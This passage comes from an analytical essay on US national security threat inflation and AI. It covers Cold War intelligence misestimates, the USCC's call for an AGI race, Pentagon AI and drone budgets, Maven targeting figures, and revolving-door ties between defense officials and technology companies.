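| First Soviet atomic bomb | CIA, 1949: mid-1950 at the earliest, most likely mid-1953 | Test on August 29, 1949 |
| Bomber gap | Mid-1950s: up to 800 Soviet long-range bombers by about 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Missile gap | 1958: up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962 | Four ready to launch in 1961 |
| Soviet buildup of the 1960s | Defense secretaries' yearly forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers | Above the top of the forecast range in 42 of 51 cases |
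| Team B | 1976: about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984 | About 235 |
| September 11 | August 2001: a warning to the president that Osama bin Laden wanted to strike inside the US, with no date or target | Almost 3,000 people killed |
| Iraq | 2002: 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons agents and a revived nuclear program | No stockpiles and no active nuclear program |

The CIA repeated its estimate that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in mid-1953 in a memo dated September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

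The missile gap is the clearest case of a false alarm that hurt nobody's career. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles, and he won. According to the Cato Institute history, he kept expanding the US missile force even after he learned from classified briefings that the United States was ahead, and the Soviets responded by building up their own.

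American forecasters then underestimated that buildup. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who favored stronger US forces, published the comparison in 1974. His work is especially useful because he followed a series of forecasts over about a decade, whereas the other cases in the table are famous because somebody got them so wrong. The underestimates also fit poorly with the simplest version of the incentive explanation, since they came from the Pentagon, which should have wanted the Soviets to look stronger.

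CIA director George H. W. Bush brought in Team B, a panel of mostly hawkish outside experts, because critics thought the agency's own analysts were too relaxed about the Soviets. Team B's exaggerations therefore came from people the government had picked to challenge the CIA, and the CIA's own estimates were generally closer to the truth.

In the Iraq case, both the agencies and the politicians were at fault. The agencies' formal estimate was wrong about the weapons, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. The White House then went further than the agencies. Vice President Dick Cheney said it was "pretty well confirmed" that the lead September 11 hijacker had met Iraqi intelligence officials in Prague, while the CIA had concluded there was no such meeting. Paul Pillar, a veteran CIA analyst, thought the administration had clearly decided on its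 policy and expected the intelligence "to support that decision". This false alarm did bring the agencies blame, perhaps because it had helped lead to a war. The Senate and a presidential commission both published scathing reviews of their work.

Misses and false alarms seem to alternate. After the surprise of 1949, agencies overestimated Soviet forces in the bomber and missile gaps, and after the embarrassment of the missile gap, their forecasts in the 1960s were too low. After September 11, officials greatly overestimated the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. Jack Goldsmith, then a Defense Department lawyer, described a panicked attitude that "assumed the worst about threats". John Mueller and Mark Stewart later calculated that the extra spending on homeland security, about $75 billion a year, would have been justified only if there would have been 300 attacks a year like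 the Boston Marathon bombing without it. The alternation is roughly what asymmetric blame predicts, since officials who make one kind of mistake will be blamed more for making it again, but a few famous cases can't prove that explanation.

### What caused the panics?

In her 2002 doctoral thesis, *National security panics*, Cramer examined three periods when the American public became far too frightened of the Soviet Union, with fear peaking in 1950, 1960 and 1980. She tested eight hypotheses about the causes. Some involved uncertainty about what the Soviets had or wanted, and others involved errors in reasoning, such as relying on a bad historical analogy. The rest involved domestic politics, including deliberate overselling, elections, militarism and deals among interest groups to support one another's programs.

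If uncertainty caused the panic of 1960, fear should have peaked when people knew least about Soviet missiles. That was in 1957, just after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By 1960 uncertainty had fallen sharply, but fear was still rising. Cramer found no significant uncertainty in the 1980 case. She also looked for the predicted thinking errors in leaders' private discussions and didn't find them. Leaders knew, for example, that their own actions were provoking the Soviets.

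Domestic politics explained the panics best. Cramer traced the 1950 panic mainly to overselling and militarism, and the other two to electoral politics and militarism. The overselling is unusually well documented. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, later explained that NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper calling for a huge military buildup, was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into action. Acheson's own department led the drafting, even though most of the money would go to the Pentagon. His support for a bigger military budget doesn't fit the theory that officials exaggerate threats only to benefit their own agency.

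Cramer studied three panics, so she can't say how often the same politics produced no panic. Her subject was public fear, not the classified estimates that intelligence agencies write. She found no psychological causes, but that doesn't contradict the experiments on power, because an effect of a quarter of a point would be hard to spot in meeting minutes.

Another of her findings, which matters a great deal for AI, is that leaders can come to believe exaggerations that were first made for political reasons, a process she calls "blowback". An official who started work in 2018 has heard warnings about China for a whole career and may sincerely believe all of them, including any that somebody exaggerated to win a budget fight.

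### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The best-documented AI case comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. In November 2024, its 12 members voted unanimously for USCC's annual *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which made 32 recommendations. The first was to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the project that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains".

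A US government commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission didn't give a specific investment strategy.

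The USCC isn't a security agency, so its report is only indirect evidence about the Pentagon or the NSA. But the commission has a similar reason to take China seriously, because there would be little reason to have it if China stopped being a worry. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress created the commission to monitor both China and the executive branch, around the time it approved normal trade relations with China.

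The commissioners make their case in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report. They cited a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, heavy state spending on chips and data centers, and Chinese interest in military AI. They also reported that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. These findings are decent evidence that China wanted a world-leading AI industry, but not evidence that its leaders had decided to build AGI or were close to overtaking the United States.

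The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for support and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also checked the 2017 plan, which aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and thought this was an ordinary goal for industrial growth. He argued that if the commissioners had good evidence that China was racing, they should have included it, though he didn't claim to know that it wasn't.

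Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3". The commissioners defined AGI inconsistently, first as AI that is as good as people and then as AI that would surpass the sharpest humans at every task, which is a much higher bar. These errors suggest that nobody who knew much about AI had checked the recommendation carefully, though they don't show that it was wrong. The commissioners also asked for an investigation into safety testing of consumer products imported from China, but made no recommendation about the safety of AGI.

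Lovely later added a reply by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who passed on the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions from meetings in China. Hsu had found no AI arms race and no Chinese Manhattan Project there. This account is secondhand and covers only the people Hsu met. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. Gwern thought winning might persuade China to start racing, and saw no plan for what would come next.

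Kuiken and the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, defended the idea in an interview with Axios (2025). Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI, and that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. In response to the lack of evidence, he said Americans should assume "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how far China has come. He didn't want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought.

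His view gained some support in January 2025, two months after the report, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was much better than many Americans had expected. But the dispute was about the Chinese government's intentions, and the release only showed what a Chinese company could do.

In May, Kuiken told a Washington audience that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain", and that Americans should assume so "at all times", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. This can be a sensible rule for planning, but as an estimate of what China is doing, it can't be proved wrong by a lack of evidence, which can always be put down to Chinese secrecy. Team B reasoned similarly. When its members found no sign of a Soviet system for tracking submarines without sound, they suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that US intelligence had missed.

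Helberg's claim was threat inflation by Cramer and Thrall's definition, at least on the evidence the commission published. The recommendation is harder to judge, because an AGI program could be a reasonable precaution even if there were only a small chance that China was secretly building one. But the commissioners never said how likely they thought that was, so Congress couldn't tell whether they were proposing a precaution or a response to a known Chinese program.

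The USCC has since described the contest differently. Its March 2026 staff paper, *Two Loops*, repeats the definition of AGI but concentrates on how China's freely downloadable models and its factories can strengthen each other. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress". Neither publication establishes what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

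### Why falling behind attracts more blame than accidents

Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI. He said he preferred American democracy to the Chinese government, then agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way". When the interviewer asked about regulation, Schriver said he would worry more if the country were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Both men wanted to avoid falling behind China.

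One reason is that politicians already have stories about falling behind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) helped produce a report on Chinese AI models whose foreword begins with Huawei, the Chinese telecom company. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that Huawei's equipment was a threat to American networks. Phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars removing it. Any official who hears that story knows what can happen when a warning about Chinese technology is ignored. In 2024, members of Congress had no similar memory of an AI accident.

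An accident also lacks an obvious enemy. Rosenberg makes this point about climate change, where frightening people has often failed to produce action, partly because no single antagonist causes the problem and no single actor can fix it. A serious AI accident could have several causes, such as a careless company, a rushed test or a model that behaved in a way nobody predicted, which makes it much harder to picture than a threat from China.

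Who would get the blame also matters. Congress would demand an explanation from the Pentagon if China fielded a better AI weapon, but if a private company lost control of its model, Congress would probably start with that company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has already said that it is the companies' duty to prevent AI models from being weaponized.

Taking accidents seriously would also mean more testing and slower deployment, which would benefit few offices besides the testers. On Friedman's theory, agencies tend to neglect threats of this kind.

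When an official warns about China and recommends going faster, the harm from a false alarm includes any accident that the extra speed makes more likely. If she doesn't expect anyone to blame her for such an accident, she will leave it out of F, her estimate of that harm, and set her threshold for warning too low.

None of this proves that officials worry too much about China. A Chinese lead might be more likely or more harmful than an AI disaster, in which case failing to prevent it should attract more blame. Blame can also shift toward agencies that overlook the dangers of AI, as when Senator Blumenthal complained in September 2026 that the Pentagon had avoided assessing them.

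## How do budgets and missions reward faster AI?

Officials who warn about a threat may gain more than protection from blame, because a warning can also lead to a bigger budget. At the Pentagon, this takes five steps:

1. Senior leaders name the threats. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) opens with a list of them, including "China's unprecedented military buildup".
2. Military planners decide what the forces need to meet those threats. They call each need a requirement.
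3. The comptroller, who is the department's budget chief, puts a price on the requirements and combines them into a request, which the president sends to Congress.
4. Congress decides how much to provide, usually through appropriations, which are laws that let an agency spend a given sum on a given purpose.
5. The agency signs contracts, which commits the money.

AI usually enters at the second step, when planners write the requirement. They could respond to China's buildup with more submarines or missiles instead of AI. But once they write AI into a requirement, an agency can cite the same warning about China every year to defend its AI program.

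The largest recent requests for AI money have depended on an unusual version of the fourth step. An ordinary appropriation generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, but a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law, needs only a simple majority, as MeriTalk explains, so one party can often pass it alone. Republicans had already used one to give defense about $150 billion for fiscal year 2026.

### AI and autonomy in three budgets

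For all of fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025, the US military operated under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's funding. This had never happened before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, including about $9.4 billion for aircraft and $1.7 billion for unmanned boats. It had never given these systems their own budget category before, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, so there is no matching total for 2025. The department spread the money widely across its budget, as Jason Sherman (2025) showed in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget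 lines in FY-26 request*, which makes it hard to say how much of it Congress approved. Overall, Congress added $18.3 billion to the Pentagon's request for buying and developing equipment, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026).

In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025), the Department of Defense also planned to spend $895 million of its 2026 reconciliation money on three programs with AI in their names. The largest, at $500 million, was for AI at Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations.

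In April 2026 the Trump administration proposed a far larger defense budget for fiscal 2027, $1.5 trillion, with $350 billion of it to come from a new reconciliation bill. The Department of War's share was $1.45 trillion, 44% more than Congress had provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets aside $102.5 billion of the reconciliation money for AI and autonomy. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small Pentagon office that tests drones, would get another $1 billion from the regular budget.

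| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved by Congress | Depended on reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No separate total for autonomy | Stopgap funding all year | None |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion for autonomy | No single total, since the money was in 348 budget lines | At least $895 million, for three AI programs |
| 2027 | $103.5 billion for AI, drones and drone defenses | Nothing final by late November 2026 | $102.5 billion |

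The 2026 and 2027 totals cover different things, so the almost eightfold increase between them doesn't measure planned growth in AI spending. Neither total includes all the AI in ordinary weapons programs.

Much of the 2027 money isn't really for AI either. The biggest part is $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance program. That includes $14.4 billion for defenses against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, such as shipping containers and leased sites. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and other technology that would let drones work together.

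Another $46 billion is for Sovereign AI Infrastructure, which is mostly government-owned computing centers for training and running AI. The program had no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The request is more than 50 times the combined maximum value of the four contracts that the Pentagon signed with frontier AI companies in 2025. If Congress provided the money, the Pentagon would no longer be a small investor in AI.

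The Department of War justified the computing centers partly by arguing that sharing AI chips would be cheaper than letting its offices keep buying them separately, in small, unconnected clusters. That is a reasonable case for buying chips together, but it doesn't explain why the department needs $46 billion worth of them. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The department classified the details, so outsiders can't compare that program with any threat.

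### The $50 billion bid and its reception

In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an Army conference that the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. He called it a one-time investment that would take the military from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. He was probably rounding the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, which was part of the reconciliation request. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats the two figures as separate, but adding them would count most of the money twice.

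By then the request was already in trouble. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans had proposed $60 billion for defense in July instead of the requested $350 billion, and that the Senate didn't vote on a plan before the November elections. Democrats won control of Congress starting in January. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026).

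The regular spending bills included much less. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DAWG. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* added $3 billion for DAWG's work and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. The Senate additions totaled less than a tenth of what the Pentagon wanted for Drone Dominance.

An agency seeking a permanently larger budget would not normally request nearly all of it through a reconciliation bill that might never pass. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), Jules Hurst, then acting as comptroller, gave three reasons for doing so: reconciliation money gives the department more flexibility over when to spend it, suits one-time increases, and suits technology that changes quickly. Another possible motive is to give Congress a reason to pass the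 bill by including popular programs in it.

Appropriators from Trump's party disliked the plan. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defense spending subcommittee, told Air Force officials that he would put priority needs in the regular budget or an emergency request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued that companies invest when they see steady orders, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money after almost a year. These objections were to the funding method, not to AI or drones. The senators also wanted to buy more drones, but through the spending bills they write every year.

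### What AI does for the mission

An agency can also benefit from AI without getting a bigger budget, if AI helps it do more of its main job. The best-known example is Maven, the military's targeting system. Two officials have given daily figures for Maven or the strikes it supported, but the figures measure different things.

| Who gave the figure | What it counts | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
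| Cameron Stanley, head of CDAO | What one fire-support team can handle, as the Army teaches it | 13 to 14 |
| Stanley | US strikes in the 2026 Iran war, in his first phrasing | More than 1,000 |
| Stanley | The same strikes, from his total of 13,000 in 38 days | About 340 on average |
| An NGA official | Targets processed before the use of computer vision | Fewer than 100 |
| The NGA official | Targets processed with computer vision | 1,000 |
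| The NGA official | Targets processed after Maven added Anthropic's Claude | 5,000 |

Stanley gave his figures at an intelligence conference, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. He compared a single team with an entire air campaign, so most of the difference may come from having many more people and aircraft. He also said "more than 1,000 a day," but the total he gave next works out to a third of that. The higher figure could be right for the busiest days.

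The NGA figures come from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). They are more useful for this question because they separate the effect of older image-recognition software from that of a frontier model. If they are accurate, adding Claude let analysts process five times as many targets. An agency whose main job is interpreting images therefore has a reason to want the next model as well.

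Still, US forces struck about 340 targets a day, far fewer than the 5,000 the system could reportedly process. Some gap is expected because many processed targets are not worth striking, but this one suggests that analysts' speed was no longer the main limit on the campaign. A model twice as fast might have changed little. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, points out that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

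CDAO also gained from Maven when the Pentagon put the whole system under its oversight in the spring of 2026 and gave it the job of securing enough computing power for frontier AI. Halperin would have expected the office to welcome both. Stanley told the conference that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go". He may well have meant it, but as the head of a growing office he also had a reason to say it.

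At the same event, Major General Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign militaries, described a 90-day effort to build an AI platform for its staff. He said the effort was "not about buying things necessarily". The agency hoped to get more out of its existing data, which would help its mission even if its budget stayed the same.

CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said it would not be misplaced to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a repost of a New York Times report. If he is right, finding out what rival countries' models can do becomes one of the CIA's most important jobs, so the comparison benefits the agency whether or not it is accurate.

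The NSA gains most directly from better frontier models. It has to find flaws in computer systems, both to repair American networks and to break into foreign ones. Anthropic's Mythos model is useful for both. When the Pentagon was cutting its ties with Anthropic, senior NSA officials argued that flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder to find and patch without Mythos. The NSA was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. The agency got to keep using the model despite the ban.

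A recently departed senior official told the Times that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". A few weeks later, Stanley used the same phrase about a slowdown. But losing a working tool would hurt an agency much more than waiting longer for the next one.

### How a new capability gets its own supporters

DAWG shows how a technology can gain an office, a budget line and people who want both to grow. It absorbed Replicator, a Pentagon initiative started under Biden to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for a possible war in the Pacific. DAWG had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the 2027 request was for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this looked like the biggest one-year increase for any defense program or office.

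Other groups now have a stake in the same technology. DAWG tests drones with the companies that make them, so those companies benefit if the office survives. In December 2025, the Army announced a $1 billion program to buy about 340,000 small drones for its combat units. The Army also has a career specialty for warrant officers who work with robotics, and the 2027 request includes $4.3 billion to train operators and build the institutions around them. Soldiers who build careers on operating drones will probably want the Army to keep buying them.

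Drones have created supporters even among the people assigned to shoot them down. The House bill would give the counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, $1.4 billion, more than the House offered DAWG. As attacking drones improve, the task force will need better defenses and can ask for more money.

Hegseth and Trump wanted this growth, and Congress was free to refuse most of it, so it didn't come from a small office outwitting Congress about its costs, as in Niskanen's model. Senate appropriators also spread their drone money across the armed services. That gives the services a reason to support drones, but it leaves DAWG with less control over the money than the Pentagon had planned.

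### The losers

Some parts of the Pentagon lose money when more goes to AI. In June 2026 Emil Michael said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the department would have to ask how many "exquisite weapons and systems" it was willing to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones (quoted in Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). "Exquisite" is Pentagon slang for advanced and very expensive. Officers and companies whose work depends on such weapons would have good reason to resist.

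Older programs did well when senators decided which parts of the reconciliation request to move into the regular budget. The Pentagon had asked for $43.4 billion in reconciliation money for multiyear missile and munitions contracts, and the Senate draft provided $40.6 billion. Senators also moved $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter into the regular budget. The Iran war had used up a lot of munitions, which is enough to explain the munitions money. The F-35 money is harder to explain by the war alone, and the program has had many years to build support in Congress.

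The war also hurt AI budgets, even though officials used it to advertise AI. Military commands buy most of their AI planning software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the war drained these accounts just as Trump was ordering agencies to adopt AI faster. The Navy's top officer said his service was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

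On June 24, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, $67.1 billion of it for defense. The request included $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs, but no dedicated line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy.

Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges this interest. His article is a good example of a constituency asking for a budget line. He also concedes that emergency requests rarely have such narrow labels, so the missing line doesn't prove that the White House had lost interest in AI. But if AI budgets were the administration's main goal, an urgent bill with $67.1 billion for defense would have been a good place for AI money.

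AI can even be a reason to cut a budget. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House spending bill cuts $1 billion from across the department on the assumption that AI will save that much. They oppose the cut and think the assumption is false. An official who promises that AI will make an office more efficient may find that Congress has already deducted the expected savings from its budget.

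### Did the money come first?

When John Sherman rejected a pause in May 2023, Project Maven had been running for six years, so AI already had a budget and some supporters. But most of the money came later, so protecting it could not have been his reason. The Pentagon didn't make autonomy a separate budget category until 2025, and it first asked for money for Sovereign AI Infrastructure in April 2026.

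More than $100 billion was at stake when Stanley gave much the same answer in September 2026. If money were the main reason for the position, such a large increase might have made officials noticeably more hostile to a slowdown. There is little sign that they became more hostile, but Sherman's earlier refusal left little room for a firmer one.

Officials can also act on money they hope to get. Pentagon officials in 2023 could easily have guessed that AI budgets would grow and that a pause might make AI look less urgent to Congress, so the order of events can't rule out a budget motive. Internal memos from 2023 that linked a pause to future budgets would be much better evidence than the order of events.

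A pause like the one proposed in 2023 would leave most Drone Dominance spending intact, because the military could still buy drones, containers and defenses against drones. A pause would affect the computing centers more, because the Pentagon wants to train models in part of them, but it could also use them to run existing models. So the budget gives officials a strong reason to adopt AI quickly and a weaker one to oppose limits on frontier AI.

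The NSA has a stronger reason to oppose a pause, because a pause would delay models that can find new flaws. If China paused too, its hackers would also have to wait for better models. That would help the NSA protect American networks but not break into foreign ones.

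## Do ties to defense and technology companies shape official positions?

Much of the money in these budgets would go to private companies, which lobby Congress, advise the Pentagon and hire its former officials. In 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives as officers. These ties have probably made it easier for companies to sell AI to the military. They are a weaker explanation for why officials oppose a slowdown, since Pentagon officials rejected one even after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for it.

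### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between government jobs and companies that sell to or lobby the government. An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it leniently. Once hired, she can ask her former colleagues in government for help. Officials who come from industry may bring their old employer's outlook with them.

*March of the Four-Stars* (Hartung and Fisher, 2023) describes two generals who promoted a product and then joined the board of the company that made it. General James Cartwright stopped the Army from canceling a surveillance balloon in 2010 and joined the board of its maker, Raytheon, after he retired. General James Mattis pressed the Army to use blood-testing equipment from Theranos, then joined the company's board for $150,000 a year. The equipment didn't work. Mattis may well have believed in it, since he later testified that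 he had put $85,000 of his own money into Theranos.

Two cases are too few to show how common these moves are, but several people have tried to count them. Hartung and Fisher, writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants a more restrained US foreign policy, traced the later careers of 32 four-star generals and admirals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared Pentagon records with tax data. The New York Times looked for former officials at investment firms, in an article that ArnoldIT's *Remember Ike and the MIC* (2024) quotes.

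| Who counted | People covered | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Hartung and Fisher | 32 four-star officers who retired from June 2018 to July 2023 | 26 joined the arms industry, including as board members, consultants or investors |
| GAO | 100,660 senior or acquisition officials who left from 2014 to 2019 | 1,718 worked for one of 14 large contractors in 2019 |
| The New York Times | Former Pentagon and national security officials, as of late 2023 | At least 50 worked in defense-related venture capital or private equity |

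81% of the four-star officers went into the industry, compared with under 2% of GAO's much larger group. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because Hartung and Fisher counted officers who had only a seat on a small company's board, while GAO counted only employees of 14 big companies. Rank probably matters too. Only 102 of the 1,718 people GAO counted were generals, admirals or senior civilians, according to *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021). The rest had worked on military purchasing.

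According to GAO's data, 2.5% of the 1.4 million other people who left the department in those years were working for the same contractors in 2019. People with power over contracts were therefore less likely to work for these contractors than other people who left. Legal restrictions on their later jobs may be one reason.

An earlier GAO study came closer to measuring conflicts of interest. It covered 2,435 former officials who worked for 52 contractors in 2006. GAO estimated that at least 422 of them could have been working on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had been responsible for in government.

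These figures are mostly about traditional weapons makers. In AI, many of the best-known moves have been from industry into government. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, came from Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon. Four of the nine leaders listed on CDAO's *Leadership* page have worked for large technology companies. Two of Stanley's deputies used to work at Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software that CDAO now oversees.

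Michael Obadal was a senior director at the drone maker Anduril before he became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025. That job includes overseeing what the Army buys. According to Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, he said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances.

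Some former officials have gone to the frontier labs instead. Sasha Baker, who leads national security policy at OpenAI, was the Pentagon's acting undersecretary for policy. Tarun Chhabra, who has the same job at Anthropic, coordinated technology competition with China on Biden's National Security Council staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Freeman Spogli Institute interview, both said they spend their time talking to governments about what AI can do for security and about its dangers. Chhabra said part of his job is getting the best possible technology into officials' hands.

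For nearly three decades, a Pentagon program has also given some serving officers year-long placements at defense, technology and finance companies. They then report back with recommendations, which Jacobin's *The Publicly Funded Defense Contractor Revolving Door* (2024) calls disguised corporate lobbying. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that it wants its officers to learn how good companies work.

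### The National Security Commission on AI

Companies can also influence policy by giving advice. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a venture capitalist and several academics. Members of Congress and cabinet secretaries had nominated the commissioners.

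Schmidt invested in AI companies while he held the post. Javers (2022) reported in *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* that Schmidt didn't publicly disclose them. He made the first investment five months after his appointment, in Beacon, a startup that used AI to manage freight. He made a handful of other direct investments in AI startups before the commission closed. Javers found no sign that Schmidt had broken any law or ethics rule, and noted that Congress had set the commission up as a group of outsiders from industry.

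In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that China's progress in AI "should concern all Americans". It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial suppliers. It also wanted tighter export controls on the equipment for making advanced chips.

Toh and Ayoub report that more than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law in 2021, with support from both parties. The House Armed Services Committee approved by voice vote a batch of 11 amendments based on the commission's work, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Congress also required the secretary of defense to report whether he would carry out each of the commission's recommendations for his department, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the law. Funding followed more slowly, as the Pentagon's AI request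 little more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Close observers of the commission disagreed about it. In *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security praised its concrete plan and was glad to see so much of it enacted. Meredith Whittaker, who had organized protests against Project Maven while at Google, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted" and said it could bring big tech companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

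Whittaker was right about the conflict, since several commissioners' companies were competing for Pentagon contracts. But the commission probably didn't give the Pentagon its views on AI. The Pentagon had started Maven a year before the commission existed. Before that, under Obama, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had made AI central to his plan for staying ahead of China and Russia. Work later became the commission's vice chair, so the Pentagon's ideas also shaped the commission. The commission probably influenced Congress more, which turned general enthusiasm for AI into specific legal duties.

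The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded a private group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to build on its work.

### Investors and executives as advisers

In the summer of 2026, officials appointed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the defense investor Blake Masters, and Theo Wold of Palantir to the 15-member Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Andreessen had already written that the greatest risk of AI is that China uses it to win global dominance, so the officials who appointed him could easily have guessed what he would advise.

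The Army went further in 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a special reserve unit. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. They help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub worry that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' products. This could happen even if the executives are honest, because people tend to recommend the tools they know best.

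### Lobbying and the China argument

AI companies still spend less on lobbying than the biggest weapons makers, but they are catching up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists followed nine AI companies that had recently won CDAO contracts or owned a large stake in a company that had. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Toh and Ayoub report that Palantir spent $4.4 million on all its lobbying in 2025, Anduril $1.7 million, and Lockheed Martin $11.7 million. Anduril has also opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island. Older contractors have long spread their work across states like this to win votes in Congress.

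In August 2025, Andreessen's firm, OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund to oppose candidates who want to slow the deployment of AI. It has raised over $100 million, but it tries to influence elections, and the officials who run the Pentagon and the NSA are not elected.

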